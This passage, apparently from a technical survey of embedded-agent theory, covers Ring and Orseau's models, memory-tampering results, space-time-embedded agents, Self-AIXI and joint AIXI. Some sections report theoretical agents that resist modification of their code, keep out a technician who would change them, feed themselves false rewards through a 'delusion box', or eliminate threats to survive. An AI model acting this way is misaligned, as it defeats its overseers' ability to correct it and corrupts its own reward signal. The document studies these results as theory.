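The machine therefore has a reason to keep the technician nearby. An agent with named successors could never have this reason, because only that agent could change itself. By the same calculation, the machine has a reason to keep out a technician who plans to install I.

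### The survival agent and the delusion box

Because the program is now part of the percept, a utility function can refer to it directly. Ring and Orseau's *survival agent* cares about nothing else. It scores 1 at each step if the program that comes back is its original one, and 0 otherwise:

$$u=1 \iff c=c_0$$

Survival in this sense requires the agent's code to stay exactly the same, so changing one line counts as death, even if the change would make the agent better at avoiding damage.

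The survival agent benefits from learning about dangers, but Ring and Orseau argue that in some environments it will stop exploring. Suppose it comes to believe that one of its two actions is safe and that the other deletes its program for one step. The agent already scores the maximum, so trying the second action would lose it a point and gain it nothing. It will never try that action again, so it won't find out if the action later becomes safe or even necessary.

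Ring and Orseau also let agents use a *delusion box*, which is any mechanism an agent can use to alter its observations before receiving them. A reinforcement-learning agent can program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. If its average reward without the box would be $\bar r$, it will start using the box once it thinks the box exists with probability above $1/(2-\bar r)$, if not sooner. For an average reward of 0.5, this threshold is two-thirds.

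In the paper's main claim, Ring and Orseau argue that under "reasonable circumstances" a reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like a survival agent if it has the delusion box and the environment can change its code. With the box switched on, the agent already gets all the reward it can, so its only remaining concern is to keep its program from being changed.

Their argument covers a special case in which the agent already knows its environment and the only program that can replace it is a simpleton that sets the box to report 0. The agent then gets a reward of 1 exactly when its program is intact, so its utility function is the same as the survival agent's. This result depends on the choice of simpleton. If the simpleton's one fixed action set the box to report 1, the rewards would continue after the replacement and the agent would have no reason to resist it. Everitt and colleagues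 worried that an agent with an easily satisfied goal would fight to stay in operation. That conclusion requires an extra assumption, such as the one in this example.

The results for the other agents are less clear. A prediction-seeking agent can use the box to feed itself predictable observations, but then it can't see threats coming. A goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use the box. Ring and Orseau suggest that it could make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

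They conclude that the knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. It gains nothing from observations it wrote itself, and it has to protect its program to keep learning, but survival alone doesn't achieve its goal. Orseau later qualified this in his interview with Muehlhauser, saying that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments and can mistake noise for information, so it might "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". He said that he, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter were finishing a paper on a version without this defect.

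Ring and Orseau call most of these results "statements" and support them with "arguments", to distinguish them from theorems with proofs. This caution is appropriate, particularly for the survival claim, where they infer how learning agents in general behave from one agent that has nothing left to learn.

### One block of memory

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring put the agent's memory of the past into the environment along with its code, and call the result a *space-embedded agent*. At each step, the agent's current policy $\pi_t$ proposes a successor $\pi'_t$, and the environment returns the actual successor, $\pi_{t+1}$.

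They first write this with separate actions and observations, as in the 2011 model, and then notice that the separate channels do no work. An environment that can read everything the agent has written can find the action there, and it can write the observation straight into the agent's memory. The machine's memory might hold its program, a log and a line that reads "work". The owner's system reads that line, adds the day's pay to the log and perhaps corrects the program. The agent and the environment simply take turns writing on the same block:

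$$V(\pi_t,h)=\sum_{\pi'_t}\pi_t(\pi'_t)\sum_{\pi_{t+1}}\rho(\pi_{t+1}\mid h')\,\Big[\gamma_t\,u(h'\pi_{t+1})+V(\pi_{t+1},h')\Big]$$

Here $h$ is the sequence of earlier policies and proposals, and $h'$ is the same sequence with $\pi_t$ and $\pi'_t$ added. The first sum runs over what the agent might write, since its policy may be random, and the second runs over what the environment might leave in its place. The weight $\gamma_t$ sets how much step $t$ counts.

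In the 2011 work, the agent's program received a complete and accurate history at every step. Here, the history appears only in the formula that scores the agent, and the agent has only what is left in the block. The optimal agent is the initial block content that has the highest expected score. This content need not include a copy of the utility function or any reasoning about rewrites.

A space-embedded agent can in principle predict that people will upgrade it with new sensors or more efficient code, whereas AIXI cannot, because its hypotheses are only about the percepts it receives from outside.

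### An environment that singles out one program

Write access also removes a kind of fairness found in the standard model, where the environment receives only an agent's actions and so must treat two agents that produce the same actions identically. Orseau and Ring point out that when the environment contains the agent's code, any agent $\pi$ has an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. Therefore, no reinforcement-learning agent can do as well in the long run as every other agent in every environment.

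They give this argument in one sentence, without a formal proof, and it depends on how the environment identifies the agent to punish. If the environment checks only the program currently running, the agent could add a meaningless line to its code and collect full reward from then on. For the argument to work, the environment has to record the agent's initial program and punish all of that program's successors.

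Agents in the standard model have no guarantee of success either, because in some worlds a wrong first action rules it out. But in those worlds the agent could have done well by acting differently. When the environment can read the agent's code, the agent could take exactly the same actions as a successful one and still get nothing.

We can still define a best agent on average despite this result. An environment that targets one program must contain a description of it, so a belief that favours simple environments gives little weight to those that target long programs. If the shortest description of a program takes 100 bits, the environments that target it get a weight of roughly $2^{-100}$. This gives less protection to short programs and to any real program that has a particular adversary.

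### Memories that may be false

*Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) studies a narrower case, in which the environment can rewrite the agent's memory but not its code. Orseau and Ring ask whether an agent with unlimited computing power could tell that its memory had been changed.

A deterministic agent can sometimes detect that its record of the past is false by working out what it would have done after each recorded observation and comparing that with the recorded action. If the record shows that the agent idled on day three, but its program never idles, the record is false.

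Orseau and Ring prove that an environment can keep altering the agent's memory indefinitely without this check detecting it, because the altered record still agrees with the agent's policy. For example, the environment could let ten days pass, delete the last five from the record, change the final remaining observation, and start again. After 100 days the agent would remember about 50, and every action it remembered would be one it would have taken.

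Orseau and Ring argue, this time informally, that even with a trustworthy clock, which would expose the missing days, the environment can still fool a prediction-seeking or reinforcement-learning agent infinitely often. In some environments, these agents eventually become predictable. The environment can then compute what the agent would have done in a different past and write out that past in full. It could alternate between two such records, so that the agent remembers observing only 0s one day and only 1s the next.

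According to another informal argument, knowledge-seeking agents do better. Their actions stay unpredictable, so the environment can invent a convincing past for them only a finite number of times. Orseau and Ring acknowledge a gap in this argument, since the environment might use some simple rule to turn a real history into a false one without predicting anything.

Their most surprising result is a theorem that in some environments with access to an agent's memory, the agent has to behave randomly to do well. Suppose the agent has two possible actions. After each of the first two steps, the environment resets the agent's memory to the same state, and it records which action the agent takes at step two. From step three on, it gives a reward of 1 if the agent takes the other action. Otherwise it gives a reward of 0 and resets the memory to that same state.

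A deterministic agent does the same thing whenever it is in the same memory state, so it repeats its second action forever and gets no reward. An agent that chooses by coin toss takes the other action half the time and averages a reward of 1/2. AIXI is deterministic, but this doesn't reduce its reward in the standard model, because the history grows at every step and the agent is never in the same situation twice.

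The coin helps because it is the only thing the environment cannot reset. A clock that the environment could not alter would do even better in this example, because the agent could take one action at step two and the other at every later step, earning 1 each time without randomness. The theorem applies to agents whose decisions depend only on memory that the environment controls.

Orseau and Ring also try to define an agent that knows its memory may be false. Such an agent has its present memory $m$, but it doesn't know how many steps have passed. It needs to know how likely each environment is to have produced that memory at some point. For an agent that only observes, they propose

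$$\rho^*(m)=\sum_q w_q\,\frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_{t\,:\,q_t=m}\gamma_t$$

where $w_q$ is the initial weight of environment $q$, $q_t$ is the memory it produces at time $t$, and $\Gamma$ is the sum of all the time weights $\gamma_t$. An environment that always produces $m$ gets full credit for it. An environment that runs through all possible memories, each once, gets credit for only one moment. With a discount factor of 0.9 and time counted from zero, a memory that appears at step 20 would have a probability of about 0.012 in that environment.

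The time weights keep the total finite but make the agent favour explanations in which it is still early. To predict its next choice, an agent that acts must also imagine having only its next memory and work out which past actions, including the one it is now considering, could have led to that memory. Orseau and Ring stop this regress by giving equal weight to all action sequences of the same length, which means ignoring what the agent knows about its own policy. They suspect that no perfect way to assign these probabilities exists.

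### The computer outside the world

We can use these models to describe much more of what might happen to the Mars rover. A rock can change any part of the rover's program or erase its log, and engineers on Earth can read the damaged code and send a repair. The damage can be accidental, and the rover can learn from experience which places are dangerous.

But the rock cannot damage the processor, because the space-embedded agent's code runs on a separate machine. That machine immediately returns the full result of any computation, even if the code, like AIXI's, would never finish on a real computer. The agent therefore still gains nothing extra from a faster program, and a long calculation doesn't drain the rover's battery. The environment can store and rewrite the agent's program but may be unable to run it.

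## Agents computed by their environment

In the second half of *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring remove the separate computer that runs a space-embedded agent's code. The environment now runs the code as well as storing and changing it, and they call the result a *space-time-embedded agent*. A rock can now damage both the Mars rover's program and its processor, and a long calculation can drain its battery.

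In Orseau and Ring's model, the agent's computations are themselves events in the environment. Orseau and Ring stress that this means more than an agent and an environment sharing a computer, since two programs on the same machine may have no access to each other.

### From two half-steps to one

At each step, the space-embedded agent's policy $\pi_t$ outputs a proposed policy $\pi'_t$, which the environment turns into the next policy $\pi_{t+1}$ according to its distribution $\rho$.

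The first change hands both halves to the environment. A distribution $\rho'$ now gives the probability that running the block's content produces a certain proposal. With $h$ for everything before $\pi_t$, the value becomes

$$V(h\pi_t)=\sum_{\pi'_t}\rho'(\pi'_t\mid h\pi_t)\sum_{\pi_{t+1}}\rho(\pi_{t+1}\mid h\pi_t\pi'_t)\Big[\gamma_t\,u(h\pi_t\pi'_t\pi_{t+1})+V(h\pi_t\pi'_t\pi_{t+1})\Big]$$

Since the environment now both runs the agent's program and determines what the program becomes, one distribution can cover both steps. Suppose the work-or-idle machine has an old processor that runs its program correctly on 95% of days, and after a correct run the program is still unchanged the next morning 90% of the time. The chance that both steps go well is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and the model can record only that number without losing anything.

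The last change is one of names. Orseau and Ring treat the pair of proposal and result as a single new state, call it $\pi_t$, and call the combined distribution $\rho$ again:

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\Big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\Big]$$

Here $\pi_{<t}$ is the sequence of states before time $t$, and $\pi_{1:t}$ also includes the state at $t$. The value of a history is the average, over the states the environment might produce next, of that state's weighted score plus the value of what follows. Orseau and Ring still call each $\pi_t$ a policy, but it is now a string of bits whose behavior depends on the environment, rather than a function from histories to actions.

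### One choice, at the start

The formula for AIXI alternates between averaging over percepts and picking the best action. The formula above only averages. Once the first bits are in place, $\rho$ gives the probability of everything that follows, so there is nothing left to maximise over except those bits:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1)$$

$\Pi^{\tilde l}$ is the set of programs of at most $\tilde l$ bits. Orseau explained the idea more simply to Muehlhauser as taking a block of memory on some computer or robot in a realistic world and asking which initial arrangement of its bits would lead to the best future.

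The cap $\tilde l$ guarantees that a best program exists, as a cap does in the resource-bounded model from the same paper. Without it, the best program might be infinitely long, for example if every extra bit helped a little. Orseau and Ring interpret the cap as the number of bits that programmers are prepared to write. It applies only to the first state, and the program may later grow into whatever memory it can find. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard adds that a finite environment would make the cap unnecessary.

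This model has no corresponding time limit, although the resource-bounded model needed one. The environment determines how much computation the agent gets, and it keeps running while a slow program calculates.

Speed therefore has a value that it lacked in the models with named successors, even if the utility function doesn't mention time. An agent can also benefit from improving the hardware that runs it. Orseau and Ring say that AIXI, AIXI*tl* and the Gödel machine, as currently defined, cannot predict or control such effects.

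### A pattern that has to survive

As an example, suppose the utility is 1 for each step at which some pattern in the agent is still intact and 0 after its destruction. The discount factor is 0.9 and the first step counts. If the pattern survives each step with probability $p$, then

$$V=1+0.9\,p\,V,\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=\frac{1}{1-0.9\,p}$$

A program of 100 bits has few defences and survives each step with probability 0.9, so it is worth 1/0.19 ≈ 5.3. A program of 1,000 bits survives with probability 0.99 and is worth 1/0.109 ≈ 9.2. If these are the only candidates, the short program is optimal for any cap from 100 to 999 bits, and the long one is optimal from 1,000 bits up. (The published formula starts counting at the second state and scales the weights to add up to 1. This changes both values but not their order.)

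A third candidate is a 400-bit installer. It is as fragile as the short program during its first step, but if it survives that step, it has turned itself into the long program. Its value is 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 9.17 ≈ 8.4.

| Program | Length | Value | Optimal for caps of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 bits | 5.3 | 100–399 bits |
| Installer | 400 bits | 8.4 | 400–999 bits |
| Long | 1,000 bits | 9.2 | 1,000 bits or more |

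The installer is a self-modifying agent, but in the formula its rewrite is just another change of state. It also has to get the missing information, for instance by learning it from the environment or copying it from a nearby disk, so whether such a program exists depends on the world as much as on the programmer.

Orseau and Ring suggest two ways to picture an agent computed by its environment. In one, the environment is a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, with several tapes. One tape belongs to the agent, but the machine uses it like any other working tape, with no special interface and no requirement that reading and writing alternate. Each additional agent has its own tape.

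The other picture is a cellular automaton such as John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. The agent starts as a square of cells, 100 by 100 if the cap is 10,000 bits, and the cells around it can be in any state. Some pattern inside the square is its "heart", and the agent scores 1 for as long as the heart exists. The threats are gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid and can destroy what they hit.

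A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so one that starts ten cells away arrives after about 40 steps. A program that puts up a defence in 30 steps saves its heart, but one that takes 50 steps loses it, even if its defence is better.

Orseau and Ring say that survival may require the agent to learn about its surroundings and react to them intelligently. But an agent may also survive without doing either. In the Game of Life, a two-by-two block of live cells is stable and will last forever in an empty region. If gliders that could disrupt it are rare enough, this inert block could be the optimal agent. Orseau seems happy for the framework to be this broad, and pointed out to Muehlhauser that it can also describe stones.

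### Actions, boundaries and goals

The formula no longer contains actions. If the rover moves its arm, the movement appears only as a difference between successive states, which someone has to decode to find it. Orseau and Ring admit that for narrow AI this may look like a step backward from Stuart Russell's bounded optimality, which looks for the best program that a given machine can run but keeps agent and environment separate. In their framework the interaction loop is "hidden in the embedding", which makes it harder to reason about what the agent does. They accept this drawback because the agent in Russell's framework can't be altered or killed.

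The agent's boundary is not permanent either. Only $\pi_1$ has a definite boundary, and it can blur as soon as the world starts running. Orseau and Ring suggest that the later states are better seen as a window onto the part of the environment that the utility function scores. The heart may drift away from its original cells. If the utility function counts all the live cells on the grid, the window covers the whole world, even though $\pi_1$ is only a small square in one corner.

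This flexibility is useful for describing a program that spreads. Orseau asked Muehlhauser how anyone could identify an AI as one entity once it had copied and split itself across many computers and robots. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) similarly supports the framework by arguing that a self-improving system might adopt a distributed design in which no single part plays the agent's role, and that a model with a fixed architecture cannot represent such a design.

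Orseau and Ring's framework leaves open whether an agent's identity lies in its first program, its utility function or its discounting, so it also leaves open what it means for the agent to die. For the 2011 survival agent, changing one line of code counted as death. Here the designer picks the pattern that has to last, the agent's "heart", and the agent can replace everything else and still receive full utility. Whether the same events count as death therefore depends on which pattern the designer picks.

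Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, tries to replace the question of identity with a matter of degree. He takes each state to be a snapshot of a mind and its score to be the pleasure minus the suffering in it. The value of being in state $a$ is then

$$V(a)=\sum_b w(b\mid a)\,u(b),\qquad w(b\mid a)\ \text{roughly proportional to}\ 2^{-K(b\mid a)}$$

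where $K(b\mid a)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $b$ from $a$. The weight $w$ measures how much someone in state $a$ should care about state $b$. Leaving aside constant factors that Leuenberger does not know, a rewrite that takes 10 bits to describe leaves a successor with about a thousand times the weight of one that takes 20.

He applies this to teleportation, in which a machine scans a traveller, destroys the body and builds a replica elsewhere. He proposes comparing the weight of the traveller's state after the trip with the weight it would have had without the trip. If the ratio is near 1, teleporting is a way to travel, and if it is near 0, it amounts to suicide. The same question would apply to programs that move between computers.

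Nobody can calculate these weights yet. They also don't distinguish between the agent and others, so the state $b$ may belong to someone else, and Leuenberger builds a theory of ethics on this consequence. The weights seem a poor guide for an agent that plans to improve itself, because they measure resemblance rather than descent. A successor that had learned a great deal from the world could count for less than an idle copy in another factory.

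Orseau and Ring note that the best program need not represent the utility function, which was already true of the space-embedded agent. A ring of stable blocks might protect the heart from most gliders without any component that represents survival. Such an agent has no utility function to rewrite, so Everitt and colleagues' question of whether it will preserve its goal doesn't arise. If a program does contain a copy of $u$ and a glider destroys it, the original $u$ still scores everything that follows.

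### Who is choosing?

If the environment computes the agent, the agent's decisions result from the environment's operations on certain bits. Orseau and Ring conclude that "genuine choice" belongs only to the processes that define the first program, such as its programmers. They add that the programmers are also part of the environment, so the agent ultimately comes from the initial conditions of the world.

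The second remark undermines the first. If an agent doesn't really choose because its world computes its decisions, then the programmers don't really choose either, because their world computes theirs. The claim that the agent doesn't choose is easier to defend as a description of the formula, which maximises only once, over $\pi_1$. A program that compares two defences and puts up the better one is choosing in the ordinary sense, as a chess program chooses a move.

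Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, asks what it means to say that an embedded agent "could have" acted differently. In a deterministic world, the part labelled "agent" produces one output, and it isn't obvious how to define what would happen if it produced another. Orseau and Ring place the choice at the first step, so they need to consider alternatives only there, where they treat every string of up to $\tilde l$ bits as possible. This is unproblematic if someone outside the world fills the memory block. If programmers inside a deterministic world fill it, the same problem applies to them, because there is only one program that they will in fact write.

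In exchange, the framework lets one ask which environments were most likely to have produced a given set of bits that implement an intelligent agent. This question can't be asked in the standard model, because the agent there exists from the first step. Orseau and Ring raise the question but don't try to answer it.

### Ranking programs from outside

An embedded agent uses time and energy to work out the consequences of its actions, which changes the situation it is calculating. A complete calculation would therefore have to include itself. Orseau and Ring say that their framework avoids this self-reference problem by computing the value of every program, taking its constraints into account, and selecting the program with the highest value. That program may reason about itself to whatever extent is useful in its environment, or not at all.

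In a game invented by Soares, an agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or crack the box and take all ten, which takes a very large amount of computation. A thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. The standard model cannot represent this game because the result depends on how the agent arrived at its action, not only on the action.

This case is easy to handle by ranking programs from outside according to their scores. A program that takes one prize scores 1. A program that works on the box at full speed overheats and scores 0. A program that works in short bursts and cools down in between scores 10, if the hardware makes that possible. Another program might overheat while calculating whether it is going to overheat, and so score 0. Whoever ranks the programs can observe that score without solving the program's problem.

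But someone has to do the ranking, and no program can do it exactly if $\rho$ covers all computable worlds. The resource-bounded model has the same limitation. Programmers who try to approximate the ranking are also inside the world, and running their computers has physical effects on it, such as heat.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that if the formula expresses the aim of people who want to build an AI, it also expresses the aim of a self-improving AI deciding what its next version should be. Unlike AIXI, an agent that regards its successors as an ordinary part of the environment has to convince itself that they will choose well, which requires reasoning about programs at least as powerful as itself. Fallenstein and Soares show that the obvious ways of doing this fail for agents that rely on formal proof.

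So the claim holds for the definition of the best program, which is all Orseau and Ring strictly need, but it doesn't extend to the search for that program. The installer's 8.4 in the example above is correct whether or not the installer can tell that the long program is safe to install, but a real installer would need some way to find out.

### Where the probabilities come from

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard calls the framework "elegant" and says it can express any kind of embedding and any kind of evolution, but he objects that it provides no way to calculate $\rho$. AIXI gets its probabilities from the programs that fit its percepts, but the embedded formula has no percepts to fit. Hibbard concludes that the framework is not the basis of a solution for agents that evolve inside their world.

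The survival example depends on numbers of this kind, and its probabilities of 0.9 and 0.99 were assumed. If the long program were a bigger target for gliders and survived with probability 0.85, its value would be 4.3, and the short program would beat it under any cap.

Soares makes much the same complaint in a footnote. The framework describes the problem people face when they build an embedded agent, but it requires them to supply a $\rho$ that already contains their beliefs about the world. It explains little about how an agent could form such beliefs from inside the world. In his example of why this is hard, a predictor considers only worlds that run for at most $t$ steps between observations. The predictor needs more than $t$ steps to check them all, so the world that runs it isn't among them, and the predictor assigns zero probability to its own existence.

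Orseau and Ring acknowledge the gap, writing that "we greatly lack insight into ρ". For the resource-bounded model, they advised starting from a universal distribution and biasing it with everything people know. Leuenberger follows this advice for minds, using the present mind-state as the only bias. This defines $\rho$, but nobody can compute it. Orseau told Muehlhauser that the aim was a framework closer to reality, not one with easy theorems, and that anyone who finds it too difficult should "blame the real world".

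Hibbard's alternative is an agent that learns models of both itself and its environment. An agent with limited resources can't work out what it would do with a faster computer, because that calculation would require the faster computer. But it can learn from its history how well it has done in different circumstances, and use the pattern to estimate what more resources would be worth. Hibbard sees no circularity in this because both models are approximate. Unlike the embedded formula, the design comes with expressions that a computer can evaluate, but it brings back separate actions and observations and so loses some of the generality he praised.

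### An automaton in a universal world

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, start from the rule that governs the world instead of an unspecified $\rho$. They want to explain why an agent should never stop learning. One common answer is that the world is bigger than the agent, so the agent cannot store a perfect solution and has to keep adapting. Earlier models limited the agent's memory or computing power by hand, but an agent that is part of the world is limited automatically.

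Their world has countably many positions. Each holds one of a finite set of symbols, and only finitely many positions are non-blank at any time. The world must be *universal*, meaning it can simulate any algorithm, and *local*, meaning every position follows the same rule and depends only on a finite neighbourhood. The Game of Life meets both conditions. A cell's next state depends on the 8 cells around it, and its state two steps ahead depends on the surrounding 24.

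An *embedded automaton* consists of three finite sets of positions in this world, for its input $x$, its output $y$ and its internal state $\theta$. It also has two functions, one that produces the output and one that updates the internal state:

$$y=\pi(x;\theta),\qquad \theta'=g(x;\theta)$$

The world's own rule has to carry out both functions, perhaps over several steps.

This restores the boundary between agent and environment that Orseau and Ring gave up. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the input positions are the only outside positions that can influence the internal ones over $k$ steps, then the automaton is equivalent to a policy with memory interacting with a partially observable environment. This is close to the ordinary reinforcement learning setting, so actions and observations have a clear meaning again.

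The automaton can't move because its positions are fixed, whereas the heart in the earlier picture could drift across the grid. A glider leaves its original cells within a few steps, so it couldn't remain an automaton of this kind. Damage is also handled differently under this definition. If something scrambles the internal cells, the result is one more update of $\theta$, given by $g$, just as it is when the automaton learns or rewrites a program in its internal state.

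The capacity bound follows from the finite number of internal states. An automaton with ten two-valued cells has 1,024 configurations. If its input never changes, it must return to an earlier configuration within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself, so it cannot produce any pattern with a longer period. Adding cells raises the limit without removing it, and the world can always generate behaviour too complex for the automaton to match. Lewandowski and colleagues mention two further constraints. An automaton has a minimum size, so it can't sense arbitrarily fine detail, and the world may need several steps to simulate one step of the automaton. Because of the second constraint, the earlier framework needed no time limit.

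In place of a utility function, Lewandowski and colleagues propose a quantity they call *interactivity*:

$$K(\text{future behaviour})-K(\text{future behaviour}\mid\text{past behaviour})$$

$K$ is again the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour, with or without access to the past. An agent scores about zero if it always does the same thing, because its future is simple, or if it acts by tossing coins, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complicated but follows from what came before. The highest score an agent can reach rises with its capacity and lies between some fraction of that capacity and roughly all of it.

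Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal. This result comes more from the objective than from the agent being embedded in its environment. Their version of interactivity for learning agents compares the prediction errors of an agent that keeps updating with those of a frozen copy, so an agent that stops updating its predictions scores zero by definition. Under the survival objective, the inert block of four cells can be optimal in a quiet region even though it never learns.

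They say that earlier work on embedded agents did not consider learning under limited capacity. This is fair, since Orseau and Ring cap the length of the first program but don't discuss how it should learn. However, the later paper's own experiment has no external environment. A neural network receives only its own previous action and tries to produce a sequence with high interactivity. Deep linear networks sustained high interactivity, and did better with more layers, while networks with a standard nonlinear component collapsed. The experiment measures how well a network can keep learning from its own actions, without an environment that runs it and could change or break it.

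## Agents that are uncertain about their own policy

An agent that chooses its successor by name knows what each name refers to, and AIXI assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step. Few real programs can predict themselves this well. In several models since 2023, the agent instead learns about its own behaviour from its record, just as it learns about its environment.

### Self-AIXI

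In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues define Self-AIXI, an agent with two sets of beliefs. The first is AIXI's weighted mixture of possible environments, ξ. The second is a weighted mixture of policies, ζ, any of which might be the one the agent is following. Percepts change the weights of the environments, and actions change the weights of the policies:

$$\omega(\pi\mid ha)=\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\zeta(a\mid h)}$$

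A policy gains weight if it gave the latest action a higher probability than the mixture did. The agent then chooses

$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a\,Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(ha)$$

Self-AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected score if ζ, its model of its own policy, chooses all the later ones. It optimises only its present action and predicts the rest, whereas AIXI plans its later actions too. Catt and colleagues consider AIXI's method wasteful because it repeats the whole search after every observation. Successful game-playing programs such as MuZero already train a network to predict the results of their own searches.

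Suppose the work-or-idle machine scores 0.6 for each day it works. Its owner services it on the first day it idles, and after that it scores 1 for each day it works. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best plan is to idle on day one and then work forever, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. An AIXI that knew about the service would do this.

Suppose a Self-AIXI machine also knows about the service but considers only two policies for itself, with equal weight. One works on 99% of days and the other idles on 99% of days. If the machine has worked every day so far, it scores its options as follows.

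| Day | Value of working | Value of idling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 6.24 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 6.24 | 8.82 |

On day one, idling would be strong evidence that the machine is an idler, and an idler would gain nothing from the service. After two days of work, it is confident enough that it will return to work after a day off, so it idles on day three and works from then on. Because of the delay, it gets 0.57 less than the possible 9.

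This calculation uses policy weights updated on the action under consideration, but one formula in the 2023 paper uses the weights from before that action. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, think the formula is probably a mistake, since it conflicts with the rest of the 2023 paper. In this example, using the earlier weights would help. The machine would idle on day one, by 4.50 to 3.46, because idling would no longer count as evidence about its policy.

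### When Self-AIXI comes to act like AIXI

Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, Self-AIXI's policy eventually becomes as good as AIXI's. The gap between the two policies' values under the environment mixture shrinks to zero on average over the histories that Self-AIXI produces.

The proof first assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy is one of the candidates in ζ. The mixture then learns to predict the agent's actions, so choosing the best present action eventually gains very little over what ζ would have done anyway. Call this gain β. If changing one action at a time can gain no more than β, the predicted policy falls short of the best one by at most

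$$\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\alpha)}$$

The number α comes from a second condition, which Catt and colleagues call being "sensible off-policy". The condition concerns how far the agent's predicted future behaviour after an action falls short of the best possible behaviour. On average, the shortfall after the least favourable action must be at most 1 + α times the shortfall after the action the agent actually takes. With a discount factor of 0.9, α must be below about 0.11, and the limit is 10β if α is 0 and about 18β if α is 0.05. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the condition holds except in some exotic cases.

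The true environment must also be among the candidates in ξ. Even then, Self-AIXI is only guaranteed to match AIXI's expected reward under their shared beliefs. For the two to earn equal rewards in the true environment, Self-AIXI's mixture must also learn to predict what AIXI would have observed there, which is not guaranteed because Self-AIXI sees only the results of its own actions.

Catt and colleagues also prove that if some sequence of policies becomes optimal in every candidate environment, Self-AIXI will too. The theorem assumes that ζ eventually does about as well as that sequence, and they have not found an interesting case that meets all the assumptions. In their experiments, a practical approximation of Self-AIXI beat a similar approximation of AIXI in three environments and tied with it in two.

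### A set of policies that includes the agent's own

The first condition is hard to meet. If the candidates are all the computable policies, they don't include Self-AIXI's own policy, which is not computable. Adding it would change ζ, which would change what the agent does, so the added policy might no longer be the agent's.

Wyeth and colleagues solve this problem with a *reflective oracle*, a device that a program can query to learn whether a given program will produce a certain output with probability above a given threshold. The program in question can also use the oracle, and may be the same program that makes the query. The answer is correct if the probability is above or below the threshold, and may be random if the two are equal.

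The oracle's random answers handle programs designed to contradict it. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether its probability of working is above one half, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. A definite yes would make it idle and a definite no would make it work, so both answers would be false. If the oracle answers by tossing a coin, the machine works exactly half the time, and in that case a random answer is allowed.

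Wyeth and colleagues take as candidates all the policies that a randomising program can compute with the help of a reflective oracle. They prove that this set contains a suitable mixture ζ and a Self-AIXI policy based on that mixture, even when the environments use the same oracle. An ordinary program can approximate some reflective oracles ever more closely, though it can't compute how close it has come.

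This fills one gap in the 2023 proof, but the proof still requires the "sensible off-policy" condition, which Wyeth and colleagues call "technical and slightly unnatural". They note that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments. More seriously, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that the condition fails for mixtures that weight all programs by simplicity, the mixtures that make an agent universal. Self-AIXI might still come to act like AIXI in those cases, but the theorem can't be used to show it.

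### Joint AIXI

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. A simpler approach predicts the whole history, including actions, with a single distribution. Researchers usually assumed that this would fail and that AIXI itself could not work as an embedded agent. Wyeth explained in a post about his paper with Hutter that he "couldn't find a solid formal proof" of the second claim, so he tried to prove it himself.

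Wyeth and Hutter define *joint AIXI* using Solomonoff's universal distribution, which predicts any sequence of symbols by averaging over all programs that might be producing it. They apply it to the sequence $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$ as if one process had generated all of it. The prediction for the next percept is

$$\xi^U(e\mid ha)=\sum_i w_i(ha)\,\nu_i(e\mid ha)$$

where $\nu_i$ is a hypothesis about the whole sequence and $w_i(ha)$ is its weight after the history $h$ and the new action $a$. Joint AIXI plans all its future actions, as AIXI does, but uses these predictions.

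Unlike in AIXI, the agent's own action changes the weights on its hypotheses. Suppose joint AIXI has two equally likely hypotheses. In one, the machine works on 90% of days and its owner pays it 1 every day, whether or not it works. In the other, it works on 10% of days and the owner never pays. If the machine works today, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 90% and the expected pay to 0.9. If it idles, the expected pay falls to 0.1. Working has no effect on pay under either hypothesis, but it is evidence for the one in which the owner pays. Decision theorists call an agent that reasons this way *evidential*. A *causal* agent counts only the effects of its action, so it would expect 0.5 either way.

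Wyeth and Hutter prove a negative result about these predictions in a very simple environment, where the agent picks 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. For some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's distribution assigns to the correct rewards shrinks to zero as the sequence gets longer. AIXI's mixture always assigns the correct rewards at least some fixed positive probability, because "the reward equals the action" is one of its hypotheses.

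They also prove that the universal distribution learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes, if one rescales its predictions at each step so that they add up to 1. Without rescaling, the distribution leaves some probability unassigned, because some programs stop producing output.

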